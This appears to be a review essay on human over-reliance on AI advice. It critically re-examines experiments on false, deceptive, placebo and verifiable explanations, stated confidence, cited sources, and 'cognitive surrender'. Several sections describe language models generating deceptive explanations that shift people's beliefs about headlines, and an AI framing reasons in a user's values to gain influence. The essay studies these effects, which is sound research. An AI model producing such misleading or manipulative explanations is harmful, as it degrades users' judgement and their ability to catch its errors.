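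Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect. They also conclude that false explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, but their figures do not support this. Afterwards, people who had seen false explanations classified 63.3% of the buildings correctly, while those who had seen only answers classified 65.4% correctly, and the difference was not significant. The group that saw false explanations had also improved by 11.2 points since the start, while the group without AI had got slightly worse.

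The paper bases the claim partly on how far accuracy fell once people no longer had the AI. It fell by 22.7 points after false explanations, but also by 22.5 points after answers without explanations. Correct advice had raised the scores of all three groups with AI help, so they had further to fall than the group without it.

These people may have learned to recognise the styles from the correctly labelled photographs without absorbing much of the text. If so, they could name a building's style but explain poorly what defines it. That would matter more to a trainee who has to explain a decision or handle an unusual case than to someone who only wants the label.

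False explanations did not appear to lower people's trust in the AI, either. Average trust was 47.1% of the maximum among people who had seen false explanations, 48.8% among those who had seen correct ones and 44.7% among those who had seen only answers. The paper does not test these small differences.

### When the advice is wrong

An explanation that clashes with wrong advice can be useful. In Morrison and colleagues' experiment, experts who had identified a bird correctly and then received wrong advice kept their own answer in 57% of cases when the photographs did not match the advice. With matching photographs, which were labelled as a right explanation, they kept it in only 29%.

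Sometimes the mismatched photographs showed the correct species. For example, when the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, all three photographs it supplied showed Tennessee warblers. An expert who compared them with the bird could see that the AI's evidence supported a different answer. Making every explanation agree with the AI's advice would remove such warnings.

Non-experts showed no significant difference of this kind, but the experiment was unlikely to detect one. They identified only about 6–8% of birds correctly by themselves, so wrong advice could overturn very few right answers. With written descriptions, experts kept their own answer slightly more often when the description was right, but that difference could be due to chance.

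The bird explanations came from image-recognition software that wasn't designed to persuade anyone. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied text that a language model wrote to defend a false claim. They had 589 Americans rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict on the headline and could revise their answer. Half also saw an explanation of the verdict. Everyone received both honest and deceptive feedback.

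The researchers produced the explanations with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, by having it complete sentences that began "This is true because" or "This is false because". To get a deceptive explanation, they gave it the wrong opening. They generated several explanations for each headline and kept the most relevant and least repetitive ones, so the experiment measures the effect of good explanations rather than average ones.

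A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.72, both statistically significant changes. Most of the harm came from the verdict, but the explanation increased each effect by over 40%.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The paper's title states this finding, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison with bare verdicts. A person who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. If people's first ratings lean towards the truth, deceptive feedback will tend to produce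 larger changes even if it is no more convincing. The researchers also did not preregister this comparison.

The researchers broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion, then checked whether the conclusion followed. People found deceptive explanations less credible when it didn't. Such logical flaws gave people some protection, but a valid argument can still start from a false premise, and checking a premise usually takes outside information.

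People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly less affected by the deceptive feedback. People who trusted AI more were more affected by a false verdict given without an explanation, but trust made no significant difference to how much influence the explanation added. A sceptical user might therefore discount an AI's verdict but still be persuaded by its explanation.

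### Arguments for and against an answer

The headline experiment did not test whether a different kind of explanation would have helped people catch the errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds, using mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The 125 participants had finished secondary school, so they knew the basics but would usually struggle to solve an exam problem themselves.

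Each person saw eight questions with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of a $3 fee. The researchers randomly divided them into five groups:

- One group saw only the AI's answer.
- Another saw a one-sided explanation, which a second model wrote after the fact to argue that the answer was right.
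- A third saw the full reasoning trace of DeepSeek R1, the model that had answered the questions.
- A fourth saw a short summary of that trace, similar to what many commercial chatbots display.
- The last group saw arguments both for and against the answer, again from a second model.

Palod and colleagues' main measure is what they call false trust, the share of the answers a person accepts that are in fact wrong. Because half of the answers were wrong, it equals

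false trust = w / (r + w)

Here r is the rate at which people accepted right answers, and w is the rate at which they accepted wrong ones.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
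| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and people who saw a one-sided explanation accepted the most. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and increase false trust compared with showing the answer alone.

On their own measure, however, the group that saw only answers had the highest false trust. A footnote acknowledges this and suggests that people in this group knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. That may well be true, but people in the other groups knew no more on average and still told the answers apart better. People who saw only answers accepted right ones just 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 16 points with a one-sided explanation and 21 with either a trace or two-sided arguments.

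The reasoning traces seem to have been informative, since they raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones practically unchanged. Summaries, like two-sided arguments, led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although the paper says only the two-sided arguments did both. The headline claim fits only the one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points but raised acceptance of right answers by much more.

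The groups were also small. Each had 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so every figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements. The difference between two-sided arguments and the answer alone is about seven judgements, which chance would often produce. Even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations is not significant by the usual standard, according to a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent. The paper's main text reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

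Two-sided arguments also had a drawback, because people who saw them accepted fewer right answers than people who saw traces. In one example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half, though the AI had made none of them. A participant who could not do the calculation had no way to tell whether these objections were hypothetical.

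Whether two-sided arguments are preferable to traces depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment, where it was wrong half the time, people made correct judgements about 60% of the time with either. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, they would be correct in 69% of cases with traces (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 46%) and 65% with two-sided arguments (0.8 × 67.7% + 0.2 × 53.1%). Two-sided arguments could still be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

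Bansal and colleagues' arguments for two possible answers likewise reduced agreement with the AI without significantly improving accuracy.

The best format also depended on whether people thought they could solve the question. On questions they felt they could solve with more time, people were right 64.0% of the time with two-sided arguments and 47.4% with the answer alone. On questions they said they could not solve, they were right 58.9% of the time with the full trace, 56.7% with two-sided arguments and 51.2% with one-sided explanations. These subgroups are smaller still, so the order could change in another experiment.

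People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. After each question, they said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model wrote afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, which DeepSeek R1 wrote while working out the answer.

People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and only 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more accurately when they found it unhelpful (66.7% correct, compared with 55.8%). Most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong, so being confused by a trace was a fair reason to doubt the answer. A company that replaced its traces with smoother text because users complained about them might remove a useful signal. With two-sided arguments, however, people judged more accurately when they found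 the text helpful.

### Harms that a count of correct decisions misses

All these percentages count right and wrong judgements, so they miss the harm that a wrong explanation can do when the decision is right. Suppose a lender correctly refuses a loan because the applicant has missed several payments, but the explanation gives her low income as the reason. The decision counts as a success, but she may spend a year finding better-paid work, apply again and receive another refusal.

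Such a count would also leave out the false beliefs in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, since the people who held them classified buildings about as well as those who had seen only the answers. A doctor who repeats a false reason to a patient, or a teacher who repeats one to a class, can spread the mistake even if the original decision was sound.

A yes-or-no score also misses changes in belief that are too small to change a decision. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, a person's rating of a true headline could fall from 4.8 to 3.2 and still be on the "true" side of the scale. Someone who has become that unsure may be easier to mislead the next time the subject comes up.

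Much personal advice cannot be scored as correct or incorrect. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied everyday dilemmas that set one value against another, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a presentation. The 121 participants first completed a questionnaire to establish which values mattered most to them. They then read three AI advisers' replies to eight dilemmas and chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

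For someone who cares more about friendship than achievement, the three replies to the birthday dilemma would be:

- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care about your friend. Both the decision and the reason match the person's values.
- Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation. Only the decision matches.
- Stay at home, because looking after a friendship also means not overextending yourself. Only the reason matches.

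People chose the adviser with matching reasons but the opposite decision 40% of the time, the one that matched on both 31% of the time, and the one with only a matching decision 29% of the time. The first adviser's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an adviser to offer an alternative, as long as its reasons reflect their values.

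A simpler explanation is possible, because the researchers inferred the matching decision from the questionnaire, and people do not always decide in line with their general values. Someone who values friendship highly might still want to stay at home before an important presentation. The adviser with the supposedly opposite decision would then have agreed with that person on both counts.

If people choose advisers for the reasons they give, an AI that has learned to frame its reasons in terms of a user's values could gain influence over decisions those values would not support. The experiment measured only which adviser people would ask, not whether they would follow its advice.

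The preference also faded when people considered the same advisers for six new tasks, such as answering an angry message or screening job candidates. They could now refuse all three advisers, and they had to choose without seeing what each would do. No adviser had a clear lead, though choices shifted towards the one that matched on both counts. Across these tasks, people refused to consult any adviser in 12% of cases and refused to let any adviser act on their behalf in 38%.

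## Why do people accept explanations they have not checked?

A false explanation does less harm if someone checks it, but people often don't. Researchers have proposed four main reasons, which can apply at the same time but lead to different predictions.

| Why people might not check | What should happen if this is right |
|---|---|
| Checking takes more effort than it seems worth | People check more when checking gets easier or mistakes get costlier |
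| The explanation gives them no way to check the answer | Explanations help only on tasks where they can expose an error |
| They take any explanation as a sign of competence | Empty or padded explanations persuade about as well as good ones |
| Having an answer in front of them makes them feel they know enough | People stop saying "I don't know", even without an explanation |

### Checking as a choice

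Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. A simple rule captures the idea. A person checks when

p · d · L > k

p is the person's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, and d is the chance that checking would reveal the error. L is the loss the person would avoid by finding the error, and k is the time and effort that checking takes, measured in the same units as L.

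Suppose a loan officer who checks the AI's output has a 60% chance of finding an error if there is one. Finding it would save 50 euros, and checking takes 2 euros' worth of her time. If she thinks the AI is wrong one time in ten, checking is worth 0.10 × 0.6 × 50 = 3 euros on average, so she checks. If she thinks it is wrong one time in twenty, checking is worth only 1.50 euros, so she doesn't, and the break-even point is one time in fifteen.

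An explanation can make her more or less likely to check. Suppose she puts the chance of an error at 5%, which makes her expected loss 1.50 euros. If the explanation points to the line on the payslip that settles the matter, and this halves the cost of checking to 1 euro, she now checks because checking costs less than the expected loss. But suppose she starts at 10%, and a fluent explanation lowers her estimate to 5% without making the answer easier to check. She then stops checking, even though the AI is no more accurate than before.

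Many explanations probably both reduce the cost of checking and make an error seem less likely. If one cuts the cost to 1 euro but also lowers her estimate of the risk to 3%, checking is worth only 0.90 euros, so she skips it. A persuasive explanation can also make errors harder to find. If her chance of finding one drops from 60% to 30%, checking is no longer worthwhile even at a 10% risk.

Skipping the check can be sensible, because if the AI really is wrong one time in twenty, checking costs her more than it saves. But she will still decide 50 of every 1,000 applications on wrong advice, and the 50 euros covers only the losses she cares about. An applicant who loses a house over a mistaken refusal would want her to check far more often.

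### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five experiments with 731 people. In most of the tasks, people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw a path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

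| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, but not clearly in small or medium ones |
| A highlighted path or the same path in words ("left, up, right") | 340, half of them from the first experiment | People followed wrong advice more often with the words |
| How obvious the error was | 286, all but 31 from the first two experiments | None of the 15 people whose path turned blue after crossing a wall followed wrong advice |
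| Pay of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | 114 | Higher pay reduced over-reliance |
| How much pay people would give up to see a path | 76 | They gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted path than for words |

Most of this fits the rule, because a highlighted path makes checking easier and higher pay makes a mistake more expensive. The 50-cent result also suggests that people could have checked more often all along.

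Two results fit this account less well. The highlighted path did not help in the medium mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that it would. The written directions contained the same information, but people who read them followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw no path at all. The researchers suggest that in both cases the explanation saved too little effort to matter. That is plausible, but without a separate measure of effort, one could say the same of any explanation that failed.

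The fifth experiment comes closest to such a measure. People could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with a path as well. The researchers adjusted the second offer until people had no clear preference. People gave up about 17 credits more for the path in medium mazes than in small ones. So they valued the path in medium mazes, where it had not clearly reduced over-reliance. They may have wanted it because it made the work easier, whether or not they used it to look for mistakes.

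The researchers also tried to keep trust out of these experiments by not telling people how accurate the AI was and giving no feedback after the practice rounds. This isolates the effect of effort but leaves out the reassurance an explanation can give. The explanations also made the AI's errors unusually easy to spot, because the path always broke a rule of the maze when the AI was wrong, for example by crossing a wall. A language model's mistaken argument seldom contains such an obvious error.

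People sometimes fail to check an explanation without choosing to. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people were more likely to trust automation too much when it was harder to verify. One reason is that people try to save effort. Another is that a demanding task can leave them with too little attention to check, and a bonus would help less with that.

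### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Even people who are willing to check an explanation need it to contain something they can check. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone only if the explanations let the person verify the AI's answer.

Some explanations make an AI's answer quicker to check than to work out. Finding the way out of a maze may mean exploring hundreds of dead ends, but following a marked path takes seconds. Similarly, if an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, a reader can confirm the answer without searching.

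Highlighting is much less helpful for checking an AI's judgment of a film review. An AI might call a review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects, even though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The review does contain the highlighted words, but the reader has to read the rest to find out whether the answer is right. Most feature weights have the same weakness.

Even a poor AI can help people who are able to verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 categories, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 50%. The AI that helps them is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell whether it is right. They accept its right answers and solve the rest themselves, which raises the first person's accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and the second's to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

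For a single decision, then, it matters little whether the explanation is faithful. A proof the AI composed afterwards is as easy to check as one it used to reach the answer, while a faithful list of a model's numerical weights may be impossible for a person to use.

Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer, and people with AI help did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In five, including the mazes, the explanations did let people verify the answer, and people with AI help outperformed both.

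The other three cases don't fit this pattern neatly. In them, people with AI help outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, although Fok and Weld judged that the explanations did not allow verification. Two of the three come from Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where showing only the AI's answer and confidence worked just as well as adding an explanation. So people can combine their own judgement with an AI's without verifiable explanations, and the explanations probably did not cause the improvement in these cases.

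Fok and Weld classify the short arguments that Bansal and colleagues used for logic problems from law-school admission tests as unverifiable. But in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT-5's fuller explanations of such problems clearly helped people. Whether a reader can verify an answer must therefore depend on how well the argument is written, as well as on the type of task.

Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree that also depends on what the reader knows. But they classified the explanations themselves, after the experiments had been published. Without an independent measure of verifiability, it is easy to classify an explanation as verifiable or not according to whether it helped. Researchers could avoid this by first measuring how long people take to find planted errors, and then testing whether the explanations improve decisions.

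The medium mazes are a problem for the theory that explanations reduce over-reliance when they let people verify the answer. Anyone could verify the highlighted path in these mazes, yet it did not clearly reduce over-reliance. Being able to verify an answer doesn't help people who don't think checking is worth the effort.

Checking an explanation can also reveal that it is wrong without showing whether the answer is wrong. In a maze, a suggested path that goes through a wall is wrong, but another path might still lead to the same exit. Someone who rejects an answer because its explanation is bad may be rejecting a right answer, as the non-experts did in the bird experiment, and still has to solve the problem. For some questions, such as whether a borrower will repay, nobody can verify the answer when the decision is made, however good the explanation is.

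### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may also treat an explanation as evidence that the adviser knows the subject, while paying little attention to its content. Psychologists test this with placebo explanations, which have the form of a reason but add no information. For example, an AI's explanation for recommending a loan might be that its analysis favours the loan.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes several experiments with placebo explanations. In one, by Eiband and colleagues, people used a system that recommended healthy choices, and placebo explanations raised their trust in it as much as real explanations did. In another, by Pias and colleagues, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave a placebo explanation than when it gave none.

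In an experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, 189 Americans learned when people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group also saw useful explanations, one saw placebo explanations and one saw none. On ten further cases without help, people who had read useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had read placebos, who did no better than those who had seen no explanations. Yet people found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying.

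This is only indirect evidence about accepting advice, because the explanations came after people had already answered.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding, and someone who thinks they understand an explanation has little reason to check it. People tend to believe they know how a familiar device works until someone asks them to describe it step by step. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues, cited by Shymanski and colleagues, found a similar illusion with AI. People who had read explanations of individual decisions overestimated how well they understood the system, and they lowered their ratings after taking a test on it.

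An explanation's length can have the same effect as an empty reason. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' explanations of their answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions ranged from trivia to university-level science, and most participants could not have answered the harder ones themselves. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy.

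The researchers then produced nine versions of the explanations, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Under the rule, a longer explanation discourages checking because it lowers the reader's estimate of the risk and takes more time to check.

How confident the wording sounded also mattered. When it matched the probability the model gave to its answer, people estimated more accurately how likely the answer was to be right, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the bird experiment, the wording had no detectable effect on reliance. Participants there could look at the bird, while most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants had little except the wording to go on. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old,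 so the size of the effect may be different with newer models.

Several studies have found that explanations do not always raise trust, as they should if they worked purely as a sign of competence. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations did not raise reported trust in any of the AI classifiers tested. Explanations that poorly reflected the workings of a classifier with 76% accuracy lowered trust in it, while more faithful ones made no significant difference. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports that full explanations of a software agent's actions reduced trust compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complex.

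*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that 213 participants trusted a system more when it explained itself, and that whether the explanation used pictures, rules or ordinary language made no significant difference. But all three formats contained real information, so the experiment can't show that people would have trusted an empty explanation as much.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of whether content matters. The study collected 3,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how plausible people found answers to common-sense questions. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the preferred answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer and another against it.

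Arguments in favour of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. If people had taken the arguments merely as a sign of competence, both ratings should have risen. Palta and colleagues suspect that a laboured defence of an obvious answer makes people doubt that it is obvious. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants, so some of the change could reflect differences between the groups.

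People do respond to an explanation's content, at least when they know enough to judge it. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Langer and colleagues in which people accepted an empty reason for a small favour but paid more attention when the favour was inconvenient. The rule for checking would predict the same, since people lose more by being fooled when the favour is inconvenient.

### When an answer is already available

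An AI can discourage people from questioning what they know even when it gives no reasons. In their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. They told it to answer briefly, so it gave little explanation that could persuade people.

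The table shows how often people declined to answer. In the paid versions, they earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Payment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, saved AI answers on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2, on request | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2, on request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
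| 3, on request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3, on request, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4, shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4, shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Only the second experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 among people without AI and 75.9 among people with it. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5, respectively.

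Some people who had the AI must also have given up right answers that they knew or would have reached by themselves. Without payment, people who had no AI gave right answers 27.5% of the time, while those who had it gave more answers but were right only 9.2% of the time.

In the third experiment, payment reduced the average number of requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised accuracy among people with AI from 11% to 16%. Under the payment terms, answering made money on average only for someone more than 50% likely to be right. People with AI were still wrong about 76% of the time and lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with about 32% and half a cent for people without it.

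Marcoccia and colleagues expected AI to weaken the effect of payment on how often people declined. Instead, payment raised that rate by similar amounts with and without AI. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to hold back, since people can still hold back when they have a reason to.

The researchers made the AI wrong on purpose, to rule out sensible use of a good tool as an explanation for the results. But the participants did not know this. Someone who usually gets good answers from a chatbot has some reason to expect another, and underestimating the risk would be enough to explain why participants rarely declined. The experiments show how badly people can do when that expectation is wrong. They can't show whether people would decline as rarely with an AI they knew to be unreliable. The leading models that the researchers tried on the same questions all failed on the hardest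 but were often right on the others, so these accuracy figures don't apply to current assistants.

It is also unclear whether people come to think they know more in general. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Fisher, Goddu and Keil in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. But in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and the accuracy of their predictions did not differ significantly between those who had used AI and those who had not. On average, both groups did better than they expected. People's extra confidence may be mainly in the answer on the screen rather than in their own knowledge.

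### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that people often stop reasoning altogether when an AI gives them an answer. They call this "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from using an AI as a tool while still thinking, as one might use a calculator.

Three experiments, with 1,372 people in all, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

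In the first experiment, people with a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. People with no chatbot had an accuracy of 45.8%. Those with one had an accuracy of 71.0% on puzzles where it was right and 31.5% on puzzles where it was wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they did not consult it.

The 79.8% is weaker evidence of surrender than it seems. Checking takes only a moment's arithmetic, but the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that many people give anyway. Unaided people got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who "followed" the chatbot would probably have made the same mistake without it. The Madrid doctors' figures had the same problem.

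Assuming people did as well as the unaided group when they didn't consult the chatbot, a rough calculation suggests they were right about 19% of the time when they consulted it and it was wrong. That is 27 percentage points below the unaided rate, so the chatbot seems to have caused about a third of the 80%, although people who consult a chatbot may be worse at such puzzles to begin with.

Shaw and Nave count a person as having surrendered whenever they consulted the chatbot and adopted its wrong answer. This includes both people who never thought about the puzzle and people who reached the same answer themselves and were glad to see the chatbot give it too. The second group may have missed the error because the wrong answer felt right.

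When the third experiment added payment for right answers and immediate feedback, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0%, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. The rule for checking would predict this, because payment makes mistakes costlier and feedback shows people that the chatbot is often wrong. Shaw and Nave reasonably emphasise that surrender persisted. People still adopted most of the wrong answers, although people without the chatbot solved 64.2% of the puzzles with the same payment and feedback.

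The results on time pressure give less support to either view. People followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time with a 30-second limit and 74.6% without one, although the limit should have discouraged checking. They solved fewer puzzles with the limit, partly because those who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer were less likely to find the right one.

The experiments show that a confident wrong answer from a chatbot leads many people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, even on puzzles that are easy to check. If people answered each puzzle before opening the chatbot, we could see how many gave up a right answer and how many had already settled on the wrong one. Wharton Executive Education (2026) also reports the researchers' broader claim that AI has become a third mode of thinking, as influential as intuition and deliberation, but the experiments did not compare the three across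 everyday decisions.

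## Which changes to the advice help people rely on it appropriately?

Researchers have tried to stop people from following an AI's wrong advice by changing what appears alongside the answer, when people see it, and what they earn for using it well.

Some of these changes help people tell right advice from wrong, while others make them more or less cautious about all advice. Suppose a warning makes people reject 10 more of every 100 wrong answers and 10 more of every 100 right ones. They are no better at telling the two apart, and if the AI is right 80% of the time, they reject eight more right answers for every two more wrong ones.

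### Stated confidence

One simple change is to show how likely the advice is to be right. When this figure is calibrated, advice with a stated confidence of 80% is right 80% of the time, and people can compare it with their own chance of being right. Someone who is 70% sure of a different answer should switch if the AI's confidence is 80%, but not if it is 60%.

In an early experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that seeing a model's confidence helped people adjust their trust from case to case but did not make their decisions more accurate. A person who knows no more than the model about a doubtful case has no better answer to use instead. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, students likewise did no better on logic problems when they saw the AI's probabilities than when they saw only its answer.

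Comparing their own confidence with the AI's can mislead people if the AI is overconfident. For some experiments in *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) simulated an adviser whose stated confidence was too high. Under their formula, advice with a stated confidence of 75% was right only about 67% of the time. A person who was 70% sure of a different answer would have switched to the adviser's and done slightly worse.

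Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found in *Show me the evidence* that people respond to a confidence figure even when it carries no information. They showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. People could use each verdict or choose to do more research. The researchers balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be right than low-certainty ones, but people still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the others.

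Confidence scores are especially hard to use when they come from more than one model. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players worked in teams, each with two AI systems. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When players said they had revised an answer because of a confidence score, they were right 52.3% of the time. They rarely gave that reason, so the figure is based on few decisions, but it suggests that a higher score from one system can be less reliable than a lower score from another.

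Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) report a more favourable result in *Engaging with AI*, which tested six kinds of support for planning meals with diabetes. Confidence levels improved people's accuracy, but questions from the AI that prompted them to reflect did not significantly improve it. This evidence is weak because only 18 people used each version and the paper sometimes confuses its conditions.

Calibrated confidence can help people tell right advice from wrong, and it is quick to read. But a model calibrated on one kind of question may be overconfident on another. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that a few confident errors could damage trust for a long time.

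### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source lets people check the AI's advice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. The AI gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both the explanation and the links.

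| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Minutes spent when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 |

People who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This is probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the AI's errors often matched what people already believed.

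Explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but people took about half a minute longer per question when the AI was wrong and about 11 seconds longer when it was right.

Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the protection the sources gave against wrong answers. Even so, whether to include the explanation depends on how accurate the AI is. In the experiment, people were right 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with both. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right 65.1% of the time with sources alone and 68.5% with both.

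People opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. That could be enough to explain the 10-point fall in wrong answers accepted, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when the linked pages contradicted it. Others treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, with 29 people saying they had rejected answers because there were no sources. This habit could also lead people to accept answers that cite irrelevant or invented pages. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, but Kim and colleagues cite research showing that AI search engines often provide inaccurate ones.

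People also accepted an AI's wrong answers less often when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. For example, the AI wrongly answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million.

Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the twelve for right answers did. The researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately, so those three questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons.

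### Evidence on the same screen

People check more evidence when it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues put two documents behind buttons next to each verdict, so people didn't have to leave the page. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. The task also encouraged checking, since people had up to five minutes per claim and their job was to assess the AI's verdict.

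One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw neither. All three groups had the documents.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's right or wrong verdicts. People who had an explanation opened less of the evidence, but they did not clearly make more mistakes. Some participants said that comparing the explanation with the evidence helped them spot errors in the AI's reasoning.

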